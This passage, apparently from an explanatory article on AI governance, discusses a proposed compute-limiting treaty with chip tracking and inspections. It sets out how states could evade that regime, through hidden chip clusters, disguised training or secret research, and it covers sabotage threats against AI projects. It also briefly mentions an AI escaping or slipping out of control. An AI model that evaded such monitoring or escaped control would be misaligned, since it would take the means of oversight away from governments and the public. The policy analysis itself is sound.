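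To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence agencies, power consumption and whistleblowers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would visit these facilities and check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking.

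The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models within its limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would allow a developer to match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. After ten years, the same limit would allow a model that now needs about a thousand times as many calculations. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or helps people evade inspection, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

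They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, cost the industry a great deal, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as intolerable.

### Cheating and sabotage

The rule on small groups of chips leaves some room for cheating. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the 10²² threshold in about a week, with no inspector present. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, but a government that hid a hundred such groups and could coordinate them perfectly would get there in a week. Slow connections between sites would make this much harder, though better methods for training over long distances would reduce this obstacle.

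A country might also fail to declare chips it already owned, or disguise training as ordinary use in a monitored facility. Secret research is the hardest to detect, since an inspector who counts chips could miss a discovery that makes most of them unnecessary. States may also refuse thorough inspections because they would let rivals see sensitive work.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable for a more basic reason, which is that breaking out of it would be too easy. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he calls hopes for a treaty "fanciful" and argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead might decide who dominates the world. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* partly supports him, since verification in its model slows the race during development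 but adds instability in the final dash.

The danger of a breakout depends on how long a cheating country would need to build superintelligence and how soon others would notice. The treaty would fail if superintelligence were three months away and inspectors took six months to find a secret project, but with superintelligence three years away, the other countries would have time to respond. This favours an agreement that starts early and keeps everyone well short of superintelligence, which is why Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

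Countries could also threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to a singularity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". Countries would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might gain time but would not stop better algorithms from spreading. If data centres became hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project could start a nuclear war.

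### Washington and Beijing

Whether the United States and China are racing at all is disputed. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear to be racing. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. They suspect that the American technology industry has exaggerated the race to benefit itself. The triple risk in their title is that the United States might lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI.

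This evidence concerns governments more than companies. Chinese developers can follow closely behind American ones without a national plan to reach superintelligence, and a secret plan would leave little public trace. Still, if the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, an American slowdown would be less risky than its opponents claim, and an American rush could prompt China to start racing.

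Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing alignment methods with rivals, which needs no treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would weaken the claim that a rival who overtakes a cautious leader will be more dangerous. In the earlier example, if the leader's methods cut the rival's risk from 30 to 20 percent, being overtaken would no longer make the launch riskier. But some alignment methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help the rival catch up.

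The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later, The Express Tribune reported. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the word "superintelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

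An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit anyone's training. Trump also gave China little reason to expect American restraint. The day after announcing the dialogue, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.
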